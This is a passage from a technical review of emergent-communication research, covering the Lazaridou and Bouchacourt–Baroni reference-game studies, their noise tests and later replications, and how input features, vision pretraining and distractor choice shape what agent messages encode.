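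The larger study that followed, presented at a conference in 2017, drew a more optimistic conclusion. It used the two-picture game with 463 concepts and took its image vectors from VGG, a pretrained network. Lazaridou and colleagues compared two sender designs. The "agnostic" sender shortens each picture's vector, joins the two results and can combine any number with any other. The "informed" sender combines them position by position in 20 learned ways, pairing the target's first number with the distractor's first number, and so on.

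Both senders succeeded almost perfectly when the players saw identical pictures. The agnostic sender used only two symbols, while the informed sender used up to 58. Purity, which measures how well the symbols match categories, ranged from 19% to 46% across eight configurations. In every configuration, purity was 15 to 27 percentage points higher than it was for shuffled symbols.

The researchers preferred the informed sender's larger vocabulary because it seemed more word-like. To check that its symbols weren't mostly synonyms, they recorded which symbol it used for each pair of pictures. They needed about 50 independent patterns to summarize the record, so the sender did use different symbols for different things. But the informed sender was built to compare pictures one number at a time, and the synonym check can't distinguish 50 numerical comparisons from 50 concepts.

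Purity has a similar weakness, because it uses only the symbol that each concept receives most often. Suppose every picture has a value from 0 to 1, and the sender sends A when the target's value is higher than the distractor's and B when it is lower. A picture at 0.9 gets A in about 90% of rounds, and one at 0.2 gets A in about 20%. An analyst who records only the most common symbol for each picture will see two groups, split at the middle of the scale. If animals tend to be in the upper half, the groups will look like a slightly noisy division into living and non-living things.

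Lazaridou and colleagues described the agnostic sender's two symbols this way. Comparing images along such a scale would explain both the pattern and the 99% success rate, which a fixed label for living things could not reach. The scale might still be related to being alive.

They then changed the game to push the agents towards concepts. In this different-image game, the sender might see a Chihuahua and a car, while the receiver sees a Boston terrier and another car. The players can't rely on details of a photograph that only one of them has seen, so they should have to use what pictures of the same concept share. The table compares the two games for the configurations that used the 4,096-number vectors.

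| Sender and vocabulary | Game | Symbols used | Success | Purity | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, 100 | Same image | 38 | 100% | 41% | 23 |
| Informed, 100 | Different image | 43 | 100% | 45% | 21 |
| Informed, 10 | Same image | 10 | 100% | 32% | 17 |
| Informed, 10 | Different image | 10 | 100% | 37% | 19 |
| Agnostic, 100 | Same image | 2 | 99% | 19% | 15 |
| Agnostic, 100 | Different image | 2 | 92% | 23% | 7 |
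| Agnostic, 10 | Same image | 2 | 99% | 21% | 15 |
| Agnostic, 10 | Different image | 3 | 98% | 28% | 12 |

Lazaridou and colleagues reported a small increase in purity. It rose by 4 to 7 points in all four configurations, but the margin over chance grew in only one. Some of the chance figures also look odd. With two symbols in use, shuffling should give roughly the same purity in both games, but the reported numbers for the agnostic sender with a vocabulary of 100 work out to 4% in one and 16% in the other. The purity scores therefore don't show that the different-image game made the symbols more conceptual.

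The researchers nevertheless concluded from their results that the symbols seem to stand for "general conceptual properties" of the pictured objects rather than low-level visual ones, though earlier in the paper they had called their evidence for this tentative.

### The 2018 replication

Marco Baroni, who had helped reach that conclusion, later challenged it in a paper with Bouchacourt. They rebuilt both games with the informed sender and a vocabulary of 100 symbols, and reported the same patterns with vocabularies of 2 to 1,000 symbols. They trained 100 pairs of agents on each game, each pair from a different random starting point, and counted a run as successful if the pair won at least 80% of its validation rounds.

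In the same-image game 96 runs succeeded, but in the different-image game only 19 did. The original study reported 100% success for the informed sender in both games, so the replication did not reproduce its performance in the different-image game. Bouchacourt and Baroni don't explain the gap. Their findings about the different-image game therefore come from agents that were considerably worse at it than the original ones.

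They expected successful agents to preserve VGG's arrangement of the pictures. VGG had learned to recognize object categories, and the two pictures in a round always showed different concepts, so its arrangement should have been useful without changes. To check, they used representational similarity analysis, which measures how closely the similarities between pictures in one network match those in another.

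| Game and outcome | Sender–receiver | Sender–input | Receiver–input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same image, 96 successful runs | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same image, 4 failed runs | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different image, 19 successful runs | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different image, 81 failed runs | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

In the same-image game, successful partners' image representations aligned almost perfectly with each other but drifted far from the input. The four failed pairs' representations stayed closer to the input. Bouchacourt and Baroni inferred that agents have to drift to communicate. The different-image game doesn't support this inference. Its failed runs drifted slightly further than its successful ones, so drift evidently happens there whether or not it helps communication.

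Bouchacourt and Baroni found that pictures of the same concept became less alike inside the sender, relative to a typical pair. In VGG's vectors, two pictures of the same concept were on average 1.94 standard deviations more similar than a typical pair. In the sender's network, that fell to 0.57 after the same-image game and to 1.07 after the different-image game. This counts against a harmless explanation for drift, in which agents stop distinguishing one dog from another because the game doesn't require it. Pictures of the same concept should then have become more alike.

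They repeated the comparison for broad classes such as mammals and furniture. The figure was 0.61 in the input, 0.30 after the same-image game and 0.75 after the different-image game. The rise from 0.61 to 0.75 is the best sign in the replication that different pictures encourage broader concepts.

Among the pairs of pictures that shifted most, two photographs of avocados went from a similarity of 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. These are extreme cases, so the averages are a better guide. An average of 0.57 is still above zero, which means that pictures of the same concept remained more alike than pictures in general, although the categories were less distinct in the sender than in the input.

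### Testing agents on each other's games and on noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni then took the best pair of agents from each game and tested it on both games and on pairs of random vectors. Guessing would win 50% of rounds.

| Trained on | Same-image test | Different-image test | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-image game | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different-image game | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Agents that had trained only on photographs won 95% or 87% of rounds with random noise vectors, which contain no objects such as dogs or chairs. Bouchacourt and Baroni took this to suggest that the agents had not extracted any concept-level information during training.

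The final test swapped the target within a pair of noise vectors. The sender's most likely symbol changed in more than 99% of 1,000 pairs, for both games. A sender that compares the two pictures should behave like this. If A means "the one with more" and B means "the one with less", swapping the target always swaps the symbol.

With 100 symbols, a sender that describes each target on its own could score at most 99%. The reported result is just above that limit, which slightly favours the view that the sender compares the target with other images.

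### How much success on noise proves

The noise test is weaker evidence against the conceptual reading than it looks, because the noise never passed through the vision network. Bouchacourt and Baroni gave the agents vectors of 4,096 random numbers in place of VGG's output, and scaled every vector to the same length. The agents therefore had no image brightness or overall vector size to compare, only the pattern of large and small numbers within each vector.

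A pattern of that kind can stand for a human category. VGG's last step calculates a score for each object label as a weighted sum of these 4,096 numbers, plus a constant. One set of weights measures how dog-like a vector is, and another measures how bus-like it is. A random vector also gets a dog score and a bus score, even though it depicts neither a dog nor a bus.

Two agents could use these weights as their vocabulary. The sender would look only at the target and name the label with the highest score, and the receiver would pick the candidate that scores higher on that label. With photographs, the pair would be using ordinary object names, more or less as people do.

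To see how they would do on noise, suppose there are $m$ labels and their scores on random vectors are independent and equally spread. The score that the sender chooses is the highest of $m$ random draws. The distractor's score on the same label is one more draw from the same distribution. Each of the $m+1$ draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the distractor beats the target only once in $m+1$ rounds, and the success rate is

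$$\frac{m}{m+1}.$$

With 19 labels this is 95%, the figure Bouchacourt and Baroni measured, and with 100 it is 99%. Real labels would do somewhat worse because their scores are correlated (a vector that scores high for "spaniel" also scores high for "terrier"). But a code made entirely of human categories could still succeed on random vectors, even if the agents didn't compare the pictures.

A protocol can succeed on noise and also be linked to object labels. One that Dessì and colleagues tested scored 43.4% on noise, where chance is 0.8%, and its normalized mutual information with the labels was 0.50.

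The sender also saw both pictures, so a relative code was enough. The result does not establish how neural networks behave in general.

The middle column of the cross-test table is better evidence that the agents were not signaling concepts, because it comes from real photographs. Agents from the same-image game won every round when they saw identical pictures, but only 72% when the receiver saw other pictures of the same two concepts. If their symbols had meant "beaver" or "bayonet", replacing one picture of a beaver with another should have mattered little. They lost more than half of their advantage over guessing, so they must have relied heavily on properties that vary between pictures of the same concept. Still, 72% is well above chance, and even agents trained for this game won only 83%.

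Accuracy on noise should be compared with accuracy on identical photographs, because both players in the noise test see the same random vectors. If they saw unrelated vectors, they would have nothing in common to talk about. Accuracy fell 5 points from photographs to noise (from 100% to 95%) for the pair trained in the same-image game, and 11 points (from 98% to 87%) for the pair trained in the different-image game. This is some evidence that the second pair depended more on what photographs contain, though it comes from one pair per game.

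### What remains of the 2017 claim

The claim that simple networks can learn to communicate about real photographs holds up well for the same-image game but poorly for the different-image game, where most of the replication's runs failed.

The association between symbols and categories also stands, since Bouchacourt and Baroni examined the agents' internal vectors and did not recalculate purity. But it does not support Lazaridou and colleagues' conclusion that symbols capture concepts *rather than* low-level properties. VGG was trained on human labels, so many directions in its output correlate with categories, and a sender that compares pictures along almost any of them may get purity above chance. The original study had no test that could distinguish such comparisons from naming, and the 72% result makes its conclusion unlikely for the same-image game.

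The 19 successful runs support the idea behind the different-image game more than the purity scores did. In that game's senders, pictures of the same concept stayed closer together, and broad classes became more distinct than in the input.

Bouchacourt and Baroni also overstate their case when they write that the agents' representations "are not capturing conceptual properties at all". That is hard to reconcile with their finding that pictures of the same concept remained more similar than average. Their results fit better with a code that partly follows categories, because the input does, and otherwise uses whatever features distinguish the two pictures.

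Lazaridou and Baroni, two of the original authors, later accepted most of the criticism. In their 2020 survey, they call the original evidence for words like "dog" or "animal" mixed, and say the noise result shows that the language consists of ad hoc signals, which probably compare shallow visual properties. Such a comparison is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish that the properties are shallow. The agents worked on the output of a late layer of VGG, and no experiment identified which properties they compared.

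### Later replications and replies

In the closest later replication, *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) found the same drift with newer vision networks. They trained agents on 1,200 photographs from the COCO dataset, using vectors from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. The sender saw only the target, and in the main experiments it sent two symbols from a vocabulary of 40. Over 15 runs, the sender's and receiver's image representations became more similar to each other and less similar to the input. The pattern held for 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length. It also appeared with ResNet and, most strongly, with CLIP.

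These agents also beat chance on random noise. Their sender never saw the distractor, so it could not compare the two candidates. Success on noise therefore doesn't require a relative code.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then tried to stop the drift. They added a penalty to the training objective that grows whenever the sender $S$, the receiver $R$ and the input $I$ disagree about which pictures are alike:

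$$L=(1-\rho_{S,R})+(1-\rho_{S,I})+(1-\rho_{R,I}).$$

Each $\rho$ is the similarity score that Bouchacourt and Baroni used. The penalty kept both agents close to the input, and they communicated as well as before, but they still beat chance on noise. This experiment shows that drift and success on noise are separate problems, though they had looked like symptoms of the same one. Agents can keep the input's arrangement of pictures and still coordinate on random numbers, much as the imaginary pair with VGG's labels would.

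The penalty did not make the messages noticeably more useful for describing scenes. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this with Winoground, a set of picture pairs whose captions use the same words in a different order, such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree. Agents did about as well on these as on noise, with or without the penalty. The penalty did raise topographic similarity, which measures whether similar pictures get similar messages, but without helping agents distinguish who did what to whom. It may have changed so little because it acts on the agents' internal vectors rather than their messages.

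The authors conclude that the language doesn't appear to encode human-like concepts. Their choice of distractors weakens this conclusion. They drew each distractor from the same category as its target, so naming the category would not have helped the receiver. The agents had to find some other difference, which may explain some of the drift away from categories.

Mihai and Hare (2019) replied with a harder game in *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games*, and their results point in a similar direction. The game had 128 candidates, and the sender saw only the target. They suspected that the messages worked like hashes, short fingerprints that identify a picture without describing it. To test this, they counted how many of the receiver's five highest-ranked pictures belonged to the target's class. If the messages fully described the object,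 all five would belong to that class.

With a pretrained vision network, the count averaged 1.84. Mihai and Hare give 1.0 as the expected value for nearly perfect hashing, but this seems too low. Their collection has ten equally common classes, so the four places after the target would contain an average of 0.4 pictures of its class by chance, raising the baseline to about 1.4. The messages carried some information about the object, but they were much closer to hashes than to descriptions. The sender could not use a relative code in this game, and the agents still had little need for object names.

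In other experiments, agents failed when the images were noise. Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, connected different pretrained vision networks through a small trainable layer. The sender saw only the target and sent a list of numbers instead of a symbol, and the receiver chose among 64 candidates. These agents performed at chance on Gaussian noise, and Mahaut and colleagues argue that the agents' protocol refers to higher-level concepts as well as low-level features. Dessì and colleagues retested the informed sender of the original study with 127 distractors, and it also performed at chance on noise.

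These results don't directly contradict the 2018 replication. Dessì and colleagues made their noise from random pixels, and the vision networks in Mahaut and colleagues' study also take images as input. A vision network may turn all noise images into nearly identical vectors, which would leave the sender with nothing to signal. Bouchacourt and Baroni's random vectors were very different from one another. The same protocol could therefore fail one noise test and pass the other, depending on whether the random numbers enter before or after the vision network.

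## Attribute lists, pretrained features and raw pixels as input

The vision network matters beyond the noise test because it determines, before the game starts, which pictures look alike to the agents and therefore which distinctions they can easily signal. Some experiments use pictures without a pretrained vision network, and others don't use pictures at all.

As symbolic input, a photograph of a black dog becomes a list of attributes, with a 1 for "has a tail" and "is black" and a 0 for "has wheels". A person has already chosen and separated the properties, so the agents only have to choose which ones to signal.

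Pretrained features are lists of numbers from a vision network that has already learned another task, often naming the object in a photograph. Two photographs of dogs usually get similar lists because the network learned to give them the same label, even though no single number has to mean "dog".

With pixel input, the agents receive 46,128 colour values for an image of 124 by 124 pixels. Their vision networks start with random weights and learn only from success in the game. Neither the input nor any earlier training identifies a dog and the grass around it as separate things.

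If the messages follow human concepts, those concepts may have come from the input and not from the communication. The 2018 study by Lazaridou and colleagues is useful for comparing attribute lists with pixels because it used the same game, learning method and overall agent design for both.

### Messages from attribute lists

The symbolic study used a dataset in which people had described everyday concepts. Removing words with two meanings, such as "bat", left 463 concepts and 573 attributes, with an average of 11 attributes per concept. The sender saw only the target's attribute list and could use an alphabet of 100 symbols. The receiver chose among five concepts, so guessing would win 20% of rounds. The agents trained on 363 concepts, and the other 100 were reserved for testing.

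| | Up to 2 symbols per message | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different messages | 31 | 293 | 355 |
| Symbols used from the alphabet | 10 | 17 | 40 |
| Training accuracy | 92.0% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Topographic similarity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The shortest messages each covered about 12 concepts on average, yet the agents still won 92% of rounds. By the ceiling formula, a sender that sees only the target can win at most about 94% of rounds with 31 equally common messages and five candidates. Giving every concept its own name could therefore raise the ceiling by only about six points. Lazaridou and colleagues suspect that agents get stuck with ambiguous codes because these already work well and better ones are hard to find by trial and error.

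The longest messages had some recognizable structure. They began with symbols 95 and 10 for 32% of the mammals, 68 and 95 for 36% of the vehicles, and 0 and 61 for 11% of the tools. The researchers suggest that these prefixes encode categories. However, the percentages don't show how many other things got the same prefixes, so it is unclear how reliably "95, 10" indicates a mammal.

They then tested the agents on objects that had not appeared in training. Some were ordinary concepts from the 100 they had held back. Others were "chimeras", which they made by drawing attributes at random, either at their natural frequencies (a mouse-like animal with wheels) or with every attribute equally likely (a square, red, furry, metallic object). The figures in brackets give the share of messages that the sender had never used in training.

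| Objects | Length 2 | Length 5 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New concepts | 74.2% (1%) | 76.8% (70%) | 81.6% (98%) |
| Chimeras, natural frequencies | 39.3% (5%) | 40.5% (88%) | 47.0% (99%) |
| Chimeras, equal frequencies | 31.2% (3%) | 32.2% (87%) | 42.6% (100%) |

Lazaridou and colleagues emphasize the result for new concepts with messages of length 10. The receiver understood most messages even though nearly all were new, which suggests that it could use their parts. But agents with two-symbol messages reached 74.2% on new concepts almost entirely by reusing old messages. Most of the success on new concepts is therefore possible without new combinations of symbols, since a mouse, for example, can get the message that already covers a rat and a squirrel.

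The chimeras are a harder test of whether messages list attributes. A code with one part for "furry" and another for "has wheels" should work about as well for a furry thing with wheels as for a real animal. But accuracy fell by more than 30 points on the chimeras. This suggests the agents relied on attributes that usually occur together, such as fur and a tail, although chimeras may also be harder to tell apart than real concepts.

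The last experiment in the symbolic study used untrained agents with random weights. They won no more often than chance, but their messages still had some structure, in that similar objects tended to get similar messages. Networks often turn similar inputs into similar outputs, so some of the structure in the attribute lists carries over to the messages without training. The researchers conclude that structured input is "perhaps, a sufficient condition" for structured language. The result also weakens the evidence from prefixes, because mammals share many attributes and a network could give them similar messages before it had learned to communicate.

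### Four games with raw pixels

For the pixel study, Lazaridou and colleagues generated images of single objects, each with one of eight colours and one of five shapes. They made 100 images of each of the 40 combinations, varying the object's location and the colour of the floor. They then trained agents on four versions of the game.

| Game | Candidates | Receiver's view of the target | Colours | Different messages | Test accuracy | Messages denoted |
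|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Same image | 8 | 1,068 | 93.6% | Location |
| B | 2 | Same image | 8 | 13 | 93.4% | Nothing clear |
| C | 2 | Object in another place | 8 | 8 | 85.7% | Mainly colour |
| D | 2 | Object in another place | 5 | 5 | 89.9% | Colour |

In game A, the agents signalled location, as people often do in similar games. Game B had one distractor instead of 19, and its 13 messages didn't match any attribute the researchers had listed. Accuracy was practically the same in both games, so it didn't show that the code had changed.

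Location was useless in games C and D, and the messages encoded colour. They did so perfectly in game D, where the researchers had also reduced the number of colours to match the number of shapes. Topographic similarity in game D was only 0.06, because the measure also included the attributes that the messages did not encode.

The researchers also used linear probes on the sender's vision network.

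| Property | Chance | Game A | Game B | Game C | Game D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object position | 20% | 95.3% | 88.6% | 85.9% | 89.4% |
| Object shape | 20% | 90.2% | 41.2% | 43.5% | 47.1% |
| Object colour | 12% | 24.7% | 63.8% | 65.8% | 82.0% |
| Floor colour | 33% | 36.4% | 45.4% | 43.8% | 42.3% |

Game D has only five colours, so the chance level for object colour should be about 20% there. Surprisingly, the network in game A encoded shape well but colour hardly at all. The same vision design can evidently learn either property from pixels, depending on the game.

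Lazaridou and colleagues describe the codes as "specialized ad-hoc naming conventions" that overfit to one game. They compare the codes to the temporary names two people invent when they repeatedly describe the same abstract figures to each other. But people start with a shared language and can explain a new name to somebody else.

### How much each property pays

Perhaps the agents simply signalled whichever property earned the most reward. The ceiling formula can test this, in an original calculation that the 2018 paper doesn't make. With two candidates and $m$ equally common names, the formula reduces to

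$$A = 1-\frac{1}{2m}.$$

Naming only the colour can win 93.75% of rounds when there are eight colours, and naming only the shape can win 90% when there are five shapes. In game D, which has five colours and five shapes, naming either one alone can win 90%.

The formula assumes that the distractor is independent of the target, so a red box can appear next to another red box. This fits the paper's sampling, which allows any picture except the target as a distractor. Excluding that one picture raises the ceiling by only about 0.02 percentage points. The researchers also simulated 1,000 rounds with players that could recognize some attributes perfectly and guessed among the candidates that matched, and the results agree with the formula to within about one percentage point.

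| Game | Property named | Formula | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Colour | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| A | Shape | 24.7% | 24.8% |
| A | Position | – | 69.3% |
| C | Colour | 93.75% | 93.2% |
| C | Shape | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| D | Colour | 90.0% | 89.6% |
| D | Shape | 90.0% | 89.2% |
| D | Colour and shape | 98.0% | 98.5% |

Reward explains game A well because, with 20 candidates, communicating even a rough position raises the reward far more than communicating colour or shape. Reward might also explain game C, where naming colour scores 3.75 points more than naming shape, although the agents' 85.7% was below the score for perfectly naming either property.

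In game D, naming colour earns the same reward as naming shape, yet the agents still settled on colour, which suggests that the vision network favours it. Each pixel consists of a red, a green and a blue value, so the network can start to separate colours almost immediately, while telling a cylinder from a capsule requires it to combine many pixels. The agents named only colour, although naming both properties would have raised the highest achievable score to 98%.

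One weakness of this evidence is that luck can also break a tie, and Lazaridou and colleagues describe only one protocol for game D. They say that the kind of protocol depended mostly on the game's settings, but a proper test would repeat the game many times and change the vision network while keeping the reward the same.

### Changing what the vision network notices

In *Mutual Influence between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) used images of objects with four colours, four sizes and four shapes, which makes 64 kinds. The receiver chose among three images, and its picture of the target could differ from the sender's in background and orientation. Messages had three symbols from a vocabulary of four, enough for one message per kind. Because every attribute had four values, the agents could win about 78% of rounds by naming only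 one attribute, whichever it was.

The researchers first trained an ordinary vision network to recognize all 64 kinds, a task that requires all three attributes. It was right more than 97% of the time. They used representational similarity analysis to measure how closely the network's similarities between pictures followed each attribute. The score was 0.633 for colour, 0.101 for size and 0.056 for shape. They suggest, as above, that colour scores highest because the network gets it directly through its input channels.

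To change this preference, they altered the labels during pretraining. Normally the correct answer for a tiny red cylinder is 100% "tiny red cylinder". Their method, relational label smoothing, mixes that answer $y_0$ with a second one, $y_r$, which spreads its weight over related objects:

$$y=\sigma y_r+(1-\sigma)y_0.$$

With $\sigma=0.6$, the label for the tiny red cylinder gave 40% of its weight to that kind of object and split the other 60% equally among the 15 other kinds of red object. The network then treated red objects as more alike. Sharing the weight among objects of the same size or shape instead produced networks whose similarities followed that attribute, with scores of about 0.75.

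Ohmer and colleagues froze these networks and let agents that used them play the game, with 20 runs for each pairing. They measured how much of the uncertainty about an attribute $O_a$ a message $M$ removed:

$$E(O_a,M)=1-\frac{H(O_a\mid M)}{H(O_a)}.$$

Messages removed 87% of the uncertainty about the attribute that pretraining had favoured, compared with 47% for the other attributes. Agents with the ordinary network signalled mostly colour. The pattern remained with a larger vocabulary and more distractors.

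This is strong evidence that the input can determine what messages mean, because the pictures, rules and reward were the same and only the pretraining labels differed. Higher reward does not explain why the agents chose the favoured attribute, since pairs that strongly preferred one attribute won 91–94% of rounds, while pairs with the ordinary network won 95.9%. Pairs whose pretraining had emphasized all three attributes did best, at 96.8%.

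The sender's vision mattered more than the receiver's. When only the sender had a special network, the messages were close to those sent when both agents had it. The receiver still had some influence, because a sender with balanced vision signalled mostly colour when its partner had the ordinary, colour-dominated network.

Language also influenced vision in further experiments, where the vision networks kept learning during the game. Receivers with the ordinary network that learned the language of a shape-focused sender came to represent shape better and colour less strongly. Across the different senders, the match between the receivers' picture similarities and the full list of attributes rose from 0.439 to an average of 0.518. This match improved only when the networks also kept training on the 64 labels. Without that training, the game still shifted vision towards whatever the messages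 described.

### A code for colour and shape from pixels

Agents can learn to signal both colour and shape from raw pixels if colour alone is not enough to succeed at the game. Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas (2018), in *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning from Raw Visual Input*, used images much like those in games A to D, again with eight colours and five shapes. Their receiver saw a single picture and had to decide whether it showed the same kind of object as the sender's.

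They trained the agents with the "obverter" technique, in which the sender uses itself as a stand-in for the receiver:

1. The sender tries each of five symbols and computes how strongly it would believe, on reading that symbol, that the message matched its own picture.
2. It keeps the best symbol and repeats the process until its confidence passes a threshold or the message has 20 symbols.
3. The receiver reads the message, looks at its own picture and answers "same" or "different".
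4. The training program corrects the receiver's weights and leaves the sender's alone. The agents then swap roles.

In early trials the researchers paired objects at random, and the messages described only colour. Choi and colleagues explain that such messages lead to the right answer for 36 of the 40 kinds of object the receiver might see, or 90%, and the observed accuracy levelled off between 90% and 92%. This explanation can't be complete, because with fully random pairs a receiver that ignored the message and always answered "different" would be right 97.5% of the time. Either the pairs were not fully random or the agents missed a better strategy.

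The researchers then set the mix so that the objects had the same colour and shape in 25% of pairs, only the same shape in 30%, only the same colour in 20%, and were paired at random in the remaining 25%. Agents that communicated only colour could now reach just 77.5% accuracy, barely better than the 74% from always answering "different", so they had a strong reason to signal shape as well.

After about 7,000 rounds of training, accuracy passed 90%, but a sender still used dozens of messages for red spheres, and the two agents used different messages from each other. By round 16,760, accuracy was 98%, and the agents mostly shared a small set of messages for each kind of object. The beginning of a message tended to give the shape and the end the colour. The message for a red box was "aaaa" followed by "c" or "e", while a red cylinder had three a's, a red sphere two and a red capsule one.

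The code is less regular than this example suggests. For some colours, it used b's instead of a's for shape. To fit the grey objects into their grammar, the researchers needed a rule that deletes letters from the shape part. The string "aaa" meant both a grey box and a yellow capsule, and a cyan box was twenty a's. A person could learn this system, but would also have to learn the exceptions.

In another run, the researchers left five combinations, such as red spheres, out of training and tested the agents on them afterwards. When only one agent saw a new combination, accuracy was 90–97%, but always answering "different" would have scored 97.5% here too. The trials in which both agents saw the new object, making "same" the right answer, are a better test. The agents were right in every such trial for three of the five objects, in 90% for white cylinders and in 80% for red spheres, with ten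 trials per object. This is decent evidence that they could combine familiar attributes.

The experiment shows that agents can develop a partly compositional code without attribute lists. But it doesn't show that they discovered colour and shape unaided. The program marked an answer correct if the two objects had the same colour and shape, so the reward, rather than the input, supplied the human categories.

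### Pretrained features with and without human labels

Most work on photographs still uses pretrained features, and how researchers pass them to the agents can matter as much as the pretraining. In *Influence of image encoders and image features transformations in emergent communication*, Vanderplaetse, Dupont and Siebert (2024) used scenes of two shapes in different relative positions, with 20 candidate images. They took features from two versions of ResNet, a network trained on labelled photographs. For each version, they either averaged the features over the whole image or kept a separate set for every location.

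Better access to a picture's content evidently doesn't guarantee a more orderly code. With the larger ResNet, averaging over locations gave 53.6% accuracy and a topographic similarity of 0.30, measured against the scenes' attributes. Keeping the locations and carefully setting the next layer's starting weights raised accuracy to 60.9% but lowered topographic similarity to 0.10. With the smaller ResNet, the same change raised accuracy from 19.5% to 61.9% and similarity only slightly, from 0.23 to 0.26.

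Pretraining on labels seems to help messages carry meaning. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) reports that messages had the most semantic content when the features came from label-trained networks. But such features aren't enough, since the agents that Bouchacourt and Baroni studied had them and still drifted away from object categories.

Pretrained features may also carry concepts from the human labels used to train them. Mahaut and colleagues describe their agents' protocol as self-supervised because the game checks only whether the receiver finds the right image, but six of their seven vision networks had learned from human annotations. They found evidence that messages refer to high-level concepts, but we would expect the same evidence if the concepts came with the features. The seventh network, DINO, had learned without labels, and pairs of different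 networks still averaged 95.3% or 99.2% accuracy, depending on message size. This shows that differently trained networks can agree on a target, but not that they would have arrived at the same concepts without the labels.

In more recent work, Omoto and Taniguchi trained their agents on photographs using DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. They found that when two messages differed by a single symbol, the photographs described were visually similar in 18.5% of cases, compared with about 1% of all pairs under the same threshold.

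Omoto and Taniguchi also tested whether the messages carried visual information that human captions leave out. For each photograph, they chose two others whose captions were about equally close to its own, but only one of which looked similar to it. An image generator then drew a picture from the agents' message, and this picture was closer to the similar-looking photograph in 63.3% of cases. The figure was 55.4% for a program that translated the messages into English, and guessing would give 50%. The messages therefore seem to contain visual information that captions miss, which might be the layout, the texture or the kind of object. The researchers leave open which.

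*Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi, 2026) comes closer to showing recognizable categories without labels, though not in a reference game. Two agents see differently cropped versions of the same photograph. One proposes a sequence of five symbols. The other compares how well that sequence and the one it would have used fit what it sees, then accepts or rejects the proposal accordingly. The agents get no shared reward for finding a target.

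The researchers compared three pairs of vision networks, all trained without labels. They measured how similarly the two networks in each pair arranged the pictures, and how often one agent, given a photograph, could pick its partner's sequence for that photograph from a set of ten.

| Pair of vision networks | Similarity between them | Right sequence found |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, both the same size | 1.00 | 92.3% |
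| DINOv2, different sizes | 0.42 | 87.6% |
| DINOv2 and MAE | 0.07 | 59.0% |

In all three conditions, some sequences that both agents used corresponded to recognizable kinds of picture. Agents with different sizes of DINOv2 shared 39% fewer sequences than agents with identical networks, but each sequence covered a similarly narrow range of pictures. When one agent had DINOv2 and the other had MAE, they shared even fewer sequences, which covered a much broader range and followed DINOv2's arrangement of the pictures more than MAE's. The study had only three runs per condition, and its examples show the pictures closest to the centre of each group, which will look more coherent than the rest. Still, it suggests that agents can develop categories people recognize without human labels, and that these categories depend on what the two vision networks have in common.

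### What success with attribute lists shows

Symbolic games produce the clearest codes, but their designers have already described the input in human concepts. To a network, "has a tail" is position 214 in a list of zeros and ones. If the designer relabelled that position "the upper left corner is bright" without changing any values, the agents would train the same way and send the same messages. Whether a message refers to a human concept therefore depends on the designer's labels. If all 573 positions stand for properties that people name, any code that tracks one of them will look meaningful.

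Symbolic games can still show what agents do with properties once they have them. Longer messages had more structure than shorter ones, which is informative because the agents could have given each concept an arbitrary serial number. The chimera test shows that a code can depend on familiar combinations even when the input separates every attribute. These findings describe how agents combine and reuse concepts, but they don't explain where the concepts come from.

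One argument for symbolic input is that people don't learn language from raw pixels either. Infants and animals can form categories before they have words for them. Akkerman, Le and Alhama take this view in *Representational Biases in Emergent Communication in a Multi-Agent System* (2023) and give agents concepts in advance. They made pictures of simple shapes in a two-by-two grid, and graphs that listed the same shapes and their relative positions. In preliminary results, agents that received graphs communicated more successfully than agents that received pictures, especially with many distractors. This supports the idea that ready-made concepts make the game easier, but it doesn't show that the messages mean more, because communication success doesn't measure meaning.

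Newer systems try to get some of this structure from the picture. *Cognitively-Inspired Emergent Communication via Knowledge Graphs for Assisting the Visually Impaired* (2025) turns each image into a graph of objects and their relations before the sender and receiver play. *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (2025) uses Slot Attention, which learns to divide a picture into a few parts, called slots, by reconstructing the picture from them. Its agents then use the slots as symbols in a different kind of game. Slots are a more interesting input for studying meaning because they can separate a dog from the grass without the network being taught what a dog is. The agents would still have to learn on their own which dogs belong together.

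Symbolic games would also be more informative if half the attributes in the list were ones that people name and half were arbitrary pixel patterns, equally common and equally useful for finding the target. Agents that receive only zeros and ones should not prefer either half. If the same agents preferred the human properties when they had to extract the attributes from pictures, the preference would have to come from the vision network or from the way the pictures are made.

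## How distractors and context decide which differences get named

An attribute helps the receiver only if the target and the distractors differ in it. Colour doesn't help tell a red box from a red sphere, even if the agents see colour well. The designer of a game therefore influences what the messages describe through how they select the distractors.

### How much a difference pays

Suppose there is one distractor and the sender sees only the target. Let $q$ be the probability that the two objects differ in some feature, such as colour. A sender that names only this feature wins whenever they differ and half the time when they match, so its accuracy is

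$$A = q+\frac{1-q}{2}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{q}{2}.$$

With one distractor, a listener that guesses wins half the rounds. If a feature differs between the target and the distractor in a fraction $q$ of rounds, naming it raises the win rate by $q/2$. With more distractors, the gain is no longer proportional to $q$, but it is still larger for features that differ more often.

Take again eight equally common colours and five equally common shapes. With random distractors, a colour-only code wins 93.75% of rounds and a shape-only code 90%. Now suppose that in some share of the rounds the program gives the distractor the target's colour and picks its shape at random as before. The formula gives these accuracies:

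| Rounds with a forced colour match | Colour only | Shape only | Colour and shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.75% | 90% | 98.75% |
| 10% | 89.4% | 90% | 97.9% |
| 50% | 71.9% | 90% | 94.4% |
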